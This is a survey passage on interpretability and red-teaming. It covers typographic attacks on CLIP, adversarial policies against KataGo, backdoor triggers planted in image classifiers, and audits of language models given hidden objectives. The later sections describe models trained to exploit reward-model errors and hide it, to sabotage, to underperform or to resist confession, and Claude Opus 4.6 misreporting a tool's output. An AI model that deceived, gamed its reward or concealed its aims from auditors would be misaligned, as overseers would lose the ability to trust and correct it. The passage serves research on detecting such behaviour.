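Text added to an image doesn't always override the picture. Noever and Noever (2021), in *Reading Isn't Believing*, tried many variations on single pictures. When the word "bee" was added to an apple, CLIP classified it as a bee with more than 98% confidence. The word "beetle" also produced "bee" when "beetle" wasn't among the options. A small "bike" on a photograph of a Model T Ford only lowered CLIP's confidence, whereas a larger "mountain bike" changed the answer. These examples are hand-picked and give no success rates, but they suggest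 that a neuron's response to a word doesn't determine whether the word will override the picture. That also depends on the word's size, its spelling and what else is there.

The group, which worked at OpenAI, noticed other worrying neurons. One linked the Middle East with terrorism, and another fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas, which OpenAI compared with earlier photo-tagging scandals. Inspecting neurons can reveal such associations before the model produces an offensive label, which is an advantage over testing. But these neurons are only warnings, because a neuron that responds to two things doesn't necessarily make the model confuse them. Failing to find a suspicious neuron is also weak evidence that the model lacks the association. CLIP could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, but the group found no San Francisco neuron and supposed that the information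 lay in a more complicated pattern.

### Written words in newer models

Vision-language models, which combine a picture model with a language model or, like CLIP, match pictures with text, still have this weakness. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which studies the use of printed stickers to attack household robots, cites SCAM, a benchmark used to test 99 such models. Their accuracy dropped by 26% on average when the pictures contained misleading words. The SCAM tests also showed that words added by computer have much the same effect as real handwriting, so the easier digital tests are informative. Connecting the picture model to a larger language model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

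*Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* attributes the weakness to the training data. Captions on the web often repeat the words visible in a picture instead of describing what it shows, so relying on lettering helps a model match pictures to captions. This explanation doesn't involve neurons, and a researcher in 2021 might have predicted the attack on the apple by reading enough captions.

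Looking inside the models has been more helpful for locating the fault. In *Dyslexify* (2025), researchers wrote wrong category names at random places on many photographs, then trained probes to read the names from every layer of several OpenCLIP models of different sizes. At the last layer, the probes identified the written word with more than 99% accuracy in every model. *Not What You Asked For* describes other analysis that traces the problem to particular attention heads, the parts of a model that move information from one place in the picture to another. These heads, in the later layers, carry the word into the summary that CLIP compares with the captions. *Dyslexify* uses this kind of knowledge to build a defence, which a list of successful attack words would not be enough to do.

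A simpler measure is to use better-worded captions, which make CLIP much less likely to classify an object by the label attached to it. This suggests that the apple is still represented somewhere in CLIP's activity, and that the error is partly due to the bare choice between "Granny Smith" and "iPod".

### A weakness in a superhuman Go program

KataGo plays Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Go enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, none had exploited the weakness that the second program found.

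KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search then tries possible continuations before the program chooses a move. Each step of this search is called a visit, and more visits make KataGo stronger.

Their adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It started from random weights and learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an ordinary Go program assumes its opponent plays as it does. An untrained adversary would lose every game to the full KataGo and learn little, so the researchers started it against early, weaker versions and moved it to stronger ones whenever it won often enough.

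The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game with the adversary ahead under the computer rules KataGo used. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After the researchers added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while the result could still change, the same adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They then trained another adversary against the corrected version. This adversary leads KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the whole group. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture, when it is too late to prevent it.

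| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (corrected version) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits (corrected version) | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits (original version) | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits (original version) | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits (original version) | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it must be beating KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness.

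A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and learned its attack. Playing without computer help, the expert beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time, and even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. People have since beaten several other leading Go programs with ring attacks. The adversary itself did poorly against two other superhuman programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

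### Repairing and explaining the Go weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. This worked well against the existing adversary, which won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 network that used just 32 visits per move.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, against the newly defended networks. It won 47% of 400 games against the same May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and seven of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still used a ring, with a slightly different approach. KataGo had therefore learned to handle the attacks it had seen without learning to evaluate rings in general. The defence made the attack require more computation, though, and the researchers think that much more such training might make it impractical.

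They also looked for the cause inside the network. They took a position with a ring, changed a single stone to break it, and compared the network's activity on the two boards. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels (groups of units that apply the same detector across the board) differed sharply. The original network and one trained on ring attacks also differed in much the same channels when given the ring position.

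That is a good clue about where the error arises, but it doesn't yet explain what those channels compute or why they get rings wrong. Wang and colleagues present it as a starting point for further work. Switching the channels off, or replacing their activity with that of the defended network, would show whether they cause the error.

### When looking inside is quicker

An activation atlas takes between a few minutes and a few hours to make, while training the ring adversary would have taken one graphics processor 2,223 days, or about six years. The researchers spread that work over many processors.

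But this mostly reflects how hard the two problems are. Checking for a mistake on a photograph takes one run of the network. Trying all 1,000 of ImageNet's category names on 1,000 photographs would take a million runs, no more than Carter's group needed to collect the activity for an atlas. So interpreting an image model doesn't save much computing, but it can suggest what to try. It is most useful when it suggests something like a baseball or "meow" that nobody would have thought of.

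The weakness also has to be something a person can recognise in a picture of what activates a neuron and then make with scissors or a pen. KataGo's weakness, by contrast, takes a long sequence of moves to set up, and its internal trace is a handful of channels in layer 26 that a Go player would not recognise. Wang and colleagues could find those channels because the adversary had already produced a ring, which they could compare with a broken one. Without the adversary, an interpreter would have had to guess that rings were worth testing, and it would then have been quicker to play one against KataGo.

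The adversary also had the advantage that every game of Go ends in a win or a loss, which gives a program a score to optimise over millions of games. There was no comparable score for the harm suggested by the neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. An outside search could easily have tested for that harm, but only after someone had thought of it and defined what counted as a failure.

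## Image classifiers with planted flaws

Interpretability tools are hard to score because nobody has a complete list of a network's weaknesses. Carter's group learned from their atlas that a baseball can make a network label a whale as a shark, but they couldn't tell how many other weaknesses the atlas had missed. If a heatmap highlights a bird's beak, the network may rely on the beak, or the method may just highlight whatever stands out in the picture. Some researchers therefore train a flaw into a network on purpose and check whether a tool can find it.

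### Twelve triggers in one network

Stephen Casper, who wrote the parable of Alice and Bob, led one such test. Casper, Li and colleagues, in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and trained it further on slightly altered data. The alterations taught it to give a particular wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appeared. They planted twelve triggers of three types:

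| Type | Triggers and wrong answers | How often they work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patch | smiley → bullfrog; clownfish → albatross; green star → orangutan; strawberry → goose | 92–98% |
| Style | jaguar → vizsla (a dog); elephant skin → ice cream; jellybeans → ruler; wood grain → capuchin | 82–100% |
| Natural object | fork → cicada; apple → bucket; sandwich → mobile phone; doughnut → spoonbill | 31–43% |

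For the patches, the researchers pasted a small image onto one in every 3,000 training pictures and changed the label. They varied the patch's colours and blurred its border so that the network couldn't simply learn to detect a sharp edge. For the styles, they used a program to repaint the whole picture in a texture such as jellybeans. For the natural objects, they used a detector to find photographs that already contained a fork, for example, and relabelled them "cicada" without altering the pictures.

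Half of the patch and style triggers work on any picture, and the other half work on only one category. For example, the strawberry makes the network label red wolves as geese but doesn't have this effect on other animals. To teach the network this distinction, the researchers also pasted strawberries onto other pictures without changing the labels.

Planting the flaws lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary pictures by 2.9 percentage points. A developer who received only the finished network would have had little reason to suspect them.

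### Heatmaps against an edge detector

Casper and colleagues first tested 16 heatmap methods on pictures that already contained a patch trigger. A developer who doesn't know about the flaw would not have such pictures. The researchers measured how closely each heatmap matched the patch's true position, using 100 pictures and two networks. They compared the methods with an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using the network.

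Most of the heatmap methods struggled to beat the edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers each part of the picture in turn, beat it consistently, though five other methods had a modest lead on average. Five of these six methods work by changing the picture and running the network again. Access to the network's internals mostly didn't help on this task, since only one of the ten methods that use the network's gradients beat the edge detector on average. LRP, which revealed the horse tag, was among the nine that did not.

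Five years earlier, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had already noticed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the edge detector's output looked strikingly like some popular heatmaps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and made a new heatmap at each step. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a heatmap that stays the same can't be showing what the network learned.

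The simplest heatmap, the gradient, shows how fast the score for an answer changes with each pixel. This heatmap changed when the network's weights changed, and so did Grad-CAM, which highlights larger regions. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, hardly changed. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM, also hardly changed.

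Methods that multiply the gradient by the input gave a more confusing result. Take four pixels of a white digit on a black background, with brightness 1, 0, 1 and 0 (all the numbers here are invented):

| | Gradient | Gradient × input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained network | 0.2, 0.9, −0.5, 0.3 | 0.2, 0, −0.5, 0 |
| Random network | −0.4, 0.1, 0.3, −0.8 | −0.4, 0, 0.3, 0 |

Both networks give the black pixels a value of zero, so both heatmaps show the shape of the digit. The signs have changed, but a viewer who looks only at the shape would find both convincing.

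In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled all the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network was no more accurate than chance on new pictures, but Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the network's answer.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions how much these tests can show. For the paper, researchers trained networks on pictures of two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed too on these tasks, so the tests may be too weak to tell good methods from bad ones. Researchers still use the tests on new heatmap methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Passing them rules out one serious defect but doesn't show that a method can find a flaw.

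### Noticing that something is wrong

A developer usually has to first find out whether a network has a problem at all. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) trained 12 normal ResNet-50s that differed only in their random starting points and compared them with 24 abnormal ones. They tested four heatmap methods as well as caricatures, which are feature visualisations of a layer's response to a picture.

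Suppose a method produces the image *z* for the suspect network and *z*₁ to *z*ₙ for the *n* normal ones, all from the same input. The suspect's anomaly score is

$$A=\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d(z,z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i,z_j)}$$

where *d* measures how different two images look. If the suspect's image is on average 0.6 away from the normal ones, and those are 0.4 away from each other, the score is 1.5. A method detected a flaw if the suspect's average score over 50 pictures was higher than that of every normal network.

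All five methods detected nearly all of the ten networks with drastic changes in training, but most of those also had visibly lower accuracy. The other 14 had subtler flaws:

| Flaw | Networks | Guided Backprop. | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted trigger | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Category number printed on training pictures | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
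| Faces blurred in training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One category left out of training | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the methods revealed that one network had been trained without any images of backpacks. Anyone who listed the network's accuracy by category would have noticed, because its accuracy on backpacks was zero.

Denain and Steinhardt designed the test to be easy. Real networks differ from one another in many ways besides their starting points, and half of the planted triggers affected 30% to 50% of the training data. The researchers therefore regard failing the test as strong evidence against a method and passing it as weak evidence for the method.

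The heatmaps were better at identifying which pictures caused the abnormal behaviour. All four heatmap methods separated pictures with the planted triggers from pictures without them, with AUCs of at least 0.94. This task was easier than Casper's, although the results seem to conflict. A heatmap only had to look different from those of 12 normal networks, and didn't have to show where the trigger was.

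### Shortcuts the user does not suspect

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts instead of triggers. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In the training data, the images in one category always had a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

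To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, the researchers added the cue to pictures that lacked it and counted how often the network's answer changed to the planted category. They called a network flawed if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue.

For hand X-rays with a tag, the flawed networks' heatmaps resembled an ideal heatmap highlighting only the tag, with similarity scores of 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the normal networks' heatmaps scored 0.46 to 0.61 even though those networks ignored the tag. A highlighted tag therefore doesn't prove that a network uses it, so it mattered that Lapuschkin and colleagues also erased the tag from a horse picture. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

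A user who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps of these X-rays wouldn't alert the user to the flaw. Their numbers are less clear, because for three of the four methods the flawed and normal networks' heatmaps were only weakly similar (0.35 to 0.39), so the flaw may have left some trace. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. However, a developer with a single network has no normal one to compare it with, and a difference between heatmaps wouldn't show what was wrong.

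The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some of them received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"):

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
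| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who weren't warned, those who saw explanations were less keen on the flawed model than those who saw none, but no group rejected it. The only group to reject it had been warned and used TCAV. A TCAV user names a concept, such as a tag, and supplies examples of it. TCAV then finds the direction in the network's activations that represents the concept and measures how strongly the network's answer depends on it.

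Explanations therefore helped most when the user already suspected a particular flaw. But a user who suspects a tag can just paste it onto other pictures and see whether the network's answer changes. The researchers used this kind of test to verify their own networks, and it worked even for the blurred background.

### Making pictures of the trigger

Casper and colleagues argue that tools that need a dataset can only reveal failures on features the dataset contains. In the second part of their study, they therefore tested nine methods that create pictures from scratch. They gave each method the wrong answer to aim for, such as "cicada", and for some triggers also the category of image that the trigger affects. Each method then produced ten images.

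The researchers then surveyed 1,000 people. Each person saw the output of one method, or of all nine together, and chose for each trigger which of eight options the images resembled. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. These are the average percentages of correct answers, with the averages by type calculated from the published scores:

| Method | Patch | Style | Natural object | All triggers |
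| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust feature-level adversaries | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| The same, with a retrained generator (new) | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE (new) | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| Feature visualisation, best version | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patches | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| TABOR, built to find planted triggers | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| All nine methods together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

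The three other versions of feature visualisation scored between 12% and 24%. Drawing the neuron for the wrong answer worked better than drawing the inner neurons that support that answer, probably because the inner neurons also respond to many things unrelated to the trigger.

An ordinary adversarial patch often looks like coloured noise, because the program that makes it adjusts the pixels directly. The best method, robust feature-level adversaries, adjusts the internal activity of an image generator instead. If *G*(δ) is the generator's image after a change δ to that activity, the program looks for the δ that makes this large (in simplified form):

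$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,t}\Big[\log p_\theta\big(\text{wrong answer}\mid x\text{ with }t(G(\delta))\text{ pasted on}\big)\Big]$$

The average covers many pictures *x* and random transformations *t*, so the patch has to work across all of them. The patch tends to resemble a real object because it comes from a generator trained on photographs. For the fork trigger, 98% of people chose the right option.

The natural objects were the easiest triggers to identify, although they fooled the network least often. They may have been easier to identify partly because the survey gave the options for natural objects as words and the options for the other triggers as images.

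No method worked for styles. Casper and colleagues suspect that TABOR scored 27% only because its images, which were essentially noise, happened to look more like the right option than the others. Multiple choice makes the tools look more useful than they would be in practice, because a real developer has neither a list of eight possible triggers nor a known wrong answer to start from.

### Searching real photographs for a trigger

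Synthetic images can be hard to describe, and they may fool a network through patterns that people don't notice. SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings) therefore looks for real pictures that have the same effect.

It first makes ten synthetic patches with the method above. It then records the network's activations in the layer before the output for these patches and for 265,457 small natural pictures. It picks the 300 natural pictures whose activations are most similar to those of the patches, excluding any for which the network already gives the wrong answer a high probability. Finally, it pastes each of the 300 onto 50 photographs and keeps the ten that fool the network best. This takes 15,000 runs of the network, compared with over 13 million if every natural picture were tested this way.

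The comparison gives more weight to activations that the synthetic patches have in common. A unit's weight is 1 minus the ratio of its standard deviation to its mean across the patches, or zero if that is negative. A unit with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.75, while one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5 is ignored.

SNAFUE can find only triggers that are in its collection of natural pictures, and it may miss some of those. When the researchers added the four patch triggers to the collection, SNAFUE put the right one in its top ten for only two of the four. In other experiments, its ten pictures had nothing obvious in common, or shared so many features that nobody could tell which one mattered.

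### Four secret triggers

The network also contained four natural-object triggers that Casper's group had kept secret. Other researchers competed to find them and to beat the 49% record. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. Yun's team set a new record by using a generator to produce patches and comparing the flawed network with a normal one. Researchers still could not identify style triggers.

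The secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Competitors had no list of options this time, but they knew which wrong answers the triggers caused. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, two entries found all four triggers, two found three, and an entry using SNAFUE found only the spoon. This is the best evidence so far that tools can identify planted objects, at least when experts use them.

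One of the two perfect entries used *TextCAVs* (2024), which works with words instead of pictures. It learns to translate CLIP's representation of a word into a direction **v** in the network's activations, and calculates

$$\mathbf{v}\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{h}}\,\text{logit}_c$$

which is how fast the score for category *c* rises as the activations **h** move in that direction. A user can test any word this way without collecting pictures. To automate the search, the method lists the words to which the flawed network is much more sensitive than an ordinary ImageNet network.

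That comparison works particularly well for planted flaws because an unflawed version of the network exists. If two networks had both learned a natural shortcut from ImageNet, the difference between them would be small, so the shortcut would not stand out.

### From planted flaws to natural ones

Casper and colleagues observe that interpretability tools had found comparatively few previously unknown bugs. They warn that finding a planted flaw may be much easier than real debugging, because planting tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the answer. They also don't regard failure on their test as strong evidence that a tool is useless, because its twelve triggers are only a small sample of possible flaws.

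Error analysis might have found some of the planted flaws too. If forks are as common in ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures as in the relabelled training data, about 33 of them contain a fork, and the network would label about ten of those "cicada". A developer looking through everything labelled "cicada" would find several pictures of forks among roughly 50 of insects. The patches and styles don't occur in ordinary pictures, so a developer would need some way to generate them. Casper and colleagues leave removing the triggers to future work, so the study doesn't show whether finding them leads to a repair.

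SNAFUE also found natural flaws in a ResNet-18. It reproduced all nine known attacks that paste a real picture onto an ImageNet photograph, including one that makes the network mistake a whale for a shark, though not always with the same kind of picture. It also found new attacks. Pasted pictures of cats made the network mistake envelopes for cartons, and pictures of small children made it mistake tandem bicycles for tricycles, probably because of what the training photographs contained. For about a fifth of 5,000 pairs of easily confused categories, the best picture fooled the network at least half the time. Between clothing and traffic objects, only one of 1,000 pictures did.

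More recently, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built an AI agent to do the search with access only to a model's scores. The agent guesses what the model relies on, generates or edits pictures to test the guess, and predicts which new pictures will score high or low. If the predictions are wrong, it revises the guess and tries again.

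The agent was tested on 130 image classifiers with known flaws. Each classifier combines an object detector with a second model that lowers the score when, for example, a bird isn't on a beach. This makes it easy to create many flaws, but because the flaws aren't trained into a network, these classifiers can't be used to test tools that look for a flaw inside a single network. A language model compared the agent's descriptions with those of three simpler methods, and chose the agent's about 60% of the time when the classifier relied strongly on the planted feature.

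The agent was worse at finding flaws that contradict common associations, such as an apron detector that works better on men. Li and colleagues suspect that biases in the agent's underlying language model affect its guesses. Ten further models each relied on two attributes. The agent found both attributes in four of the five models that required both, but in only one of the five models for which either was enough, probably because it stopped after finding the first.

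The agent also found dependencies in widely used models that, according to Li and colleagues, nobody had reported. CLIP relied on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and YOLOv8, which they tested as a detector for self-driving cars, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. This matters because a car most needs to detect pedestrians who step into the road elsewhere. The agent found the crosswalk dependency without seeing the model's internals, but it tested the idea on generated pictures, and Li and colleagues didn't measure how many real pedestrians the detector misses.

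*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates the search for flaws. Its method maps how the concepts inside a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, influence one another, and looks for concepts that strongly support a category but rarely appear with it. The paper gives examples for "freight car" and "hummingbird" in a network trained on ImageNet. Nobody planted those flaws, so there is no way to tell how many others the method missed.

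## Language models with planted behaviours

Researchers also plant flaws in language models. They call the result a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. A planted behaviour can be harder to find than a fork in a photograph, because it may affect answers on any subject and researchers can train the model to deny it.

### A model that played to its grader

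Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. If the reward model scores some kinds of answer too highly, the chatbot can learn to exploit the error. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a model to exploit such errors, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it.

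According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the model was first trained on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford paper that listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, but others were dangerous, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also acted on the five left out of this training, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just 47 separate habits.

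Three of the teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and failed. Because it lacked both the weights and the data, the results alone don't show which of the two mattered.

The successful teams questioned the model, searched the training data and used sparse autoencoders. An auditor can use an autoencoder's features to find the training texts that activate them, which in this case were the documents about reward models. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success at this task depended crucially on access to the training data.

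Later audits support this. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained without the fictitious paper. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a search engine for incriminating documents.

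Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the audit again with a new tool, the natural language autoencoder. One language model, *V*, describes a set of activations **h** in words, and another, *R*, tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training makes the average error small:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\mathbf{h}-R(V(\mathbf{h}))\big\|^2$$

Activations are harder to rebuild from a description that omits something important. But the formula doesn't reward descriptions for being true, and they often contain invented details. The researchers trust a claim more when it recurs at several neighbouring words.

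Agents could identify the objective without any training data by using this tool and ordinary conversation. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's activations, and found the chocolate described as a known bias of reward models. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text didn't reliably help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the 52 preferences.

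The tool has an advantage here, because *V* starts as a copy of the model under investigation and so has already been trained on text about the fictitious paper. Its success also depends on the layer, since versions trained on a later layer mentioned individual preferences but never reward models. Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, often searched for "reward model" and found them almost immediately. Agents with all the training data did worse, because they mostly searched the later stages, where they expected the fault to originate.

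### Fifty-six models to audit

Comparing tools requires more than one model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, show up all the time, while others, such as a bias towards Russia's interests in policy discussions, show up only in certain contexts.

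The researchers planted each behaviour in four ways. The model learned it either from example conversations or from documents describing it, and then received either milder or stronger training against confessing. An AI agent audited every model 16 times with each tool. It could make ten guesses per audit, and one correct guess was enough, so the success rates are generous:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
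| --- | --- |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| No extra tool | 35.5% |
| The first three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text outside the chat format. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts at once. Without it, these tools were no better than chatting.

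Only the last tool in the table changes the model's internals, and it did harm because steered models confessed to misconduct they had never learned, which the agent wasted time investigating. The other internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, but lowered it by three to four percentage points with the stronger training.

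One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. In one version of the model, the agent found it in one of 16 audits by chatting, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. With two of the tools that use a helper, the agent found it in 15. Another model gives only praise to people who work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. No internal tool revealed this behaviour, but the agent found it in 14 or 15 of 16 audits with the tool that writes the user's next message, because the model produced imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic.

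The comparison isn't entirely fair to the internal tools. Most of them read activations from the same 50 general questions, with no helper to choose better ones. A behaviour reserved for Anthropic's staff might leave no trace in those activations. The agent also failed to use clues it had. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features for the format of competition problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding.

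Questioning a model can also fail to reveal a planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an auditing game by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which auditors who could only question the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

### The same quirk trained in different ways

The differences between the 56 models raise the question of how much an audit depends on the method used to plant the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues could not fully answer it, because their models also differed in how strongly they showed the behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models with three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. To control for strength, they adjusted the training within each group until the models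 showed the quirk about equally often.

They used seven training methods. Most add the quirk to a finished model, which is the usual practice. The most realistic one rewrites part of the data from the model's original preference training, when the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The model then learns the quirk along with everything else it learns at that stage.

Most of their tests compare the altered model with an unaltered one. The researchers ran both on 10,000 prompts with answers and averaged the difference in activations:

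$$\mathbf{d}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\mathbf{h}_i^{\text{altered}}-\mathbf{h}_i^{\text{original}}\big)$$

They tried four techniques:

- Activation steering adds a multiple of **d** to the model's activations while it writes, which exaggerates whatever the training changed.
- The logit lens applies the model's last step, which turns activations into scores for possible next words, directly to **d**, and lists the words that score highest.
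- The Jacobian lens does the same after correcting for how representations change between layers.
- The activation oracle, which Sheshadri and colleagues also used, answers questions about the activations.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) had used the last technique on models that play a guessing game, and the oracle could reveal a secret word that the model was trained never to say. Szablewski and colleagues set a harder task, in which the activations came from prompts unrelated to the quirk. A language model that hadn't been told about the quirk had to work it out from the oracle's answers.

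The oracle's success varied greatly with the training method, although the models behaved alike. It did especially badly on "students", which learned the quirk by imitating the answers of another altered model:

| How the model got its quirk | Quirk identified with the oracle |
| --- | --- |
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, within the original preference stage | 10.8% |
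| Imitating a model trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Imitating a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Imitating a model trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data have an unnatural style, which leaves a trace in the model separate from the quirk. A student model is trained only on its teacher's normal answers, so it learns the quirk without that trace. If they are right, some earlier successes came from detecting odd training data.

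*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) had earlier given a similar warning. It used differences in activations on unrelated text to identify what 33 altered models had been trained for, but described these traces as artificially strong and recommended diluting the training data with unrelated material. Szablewski and colleagues mixed the two in equal parts. In eight comparisons with the oracle, dilution made the quirk harder to find in two and easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

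No training method was consistently the easiest to interpret. The ranking changed with the quirk, the technique and the base model, and generating the submarine data in a different way also changed the results. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference in the cake models, the only ones tested this way, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the variation. The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, but left them out of the main results because they gave so little signal.

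A tool's success rate on planted behaviours depends as much on how they were planted as on the tool. If a tool finds 80% of the quirks planted in one way and 10% of those planted in another, we can't tell how many natural faults it would find, because we don't know which kind of planting resembles them. The realistic method gives some reason for pessimism. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours from even earlier stages of training to be harder to find, though they haven't tested this.

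The techniques also generally worked best when the unaltered model was available for comparison. As with the image models, a developer looking for a natural fault has no copy of the model that differs only in lacking the fault. Earlier versions exist, but they differ from the new one in everything the model has learned since.

These experiments used models with about a billion parameters and harmless quirks, so the figures may not apply to large models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) warns that narrow training can damage a model's general abilities, making the model a poor substitute for a normal one. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that an oracle given extra training on a planted model's activations can lose the ability to detect particular concepts, even though one would expect it to specialise in them.

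### Audits before release

Some developers now interpret their own models before releasing them. Anthropic first reported doing this in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which describes its safety tests of that model. Its audits still rely heavily on observing behaviour, which can be enough when a model does not conceal what it is doing.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested this with five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of them trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. An automated program generated about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who didn't know which models were which then studied the results and classified all five correctly within two hours. Only one saboteur stood out in the program's summaries and average scores. The other two had openly stated their intentions in some conversations, but their averages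 didn't stand out because even the harmless versions misbehaved fairly often.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, provides examples of behaviours that nobody planted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a test in which a rigged calculation tool returned 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. An automated audit of the model's behaviour found this habit, and researchers then used interpretation to explain it.

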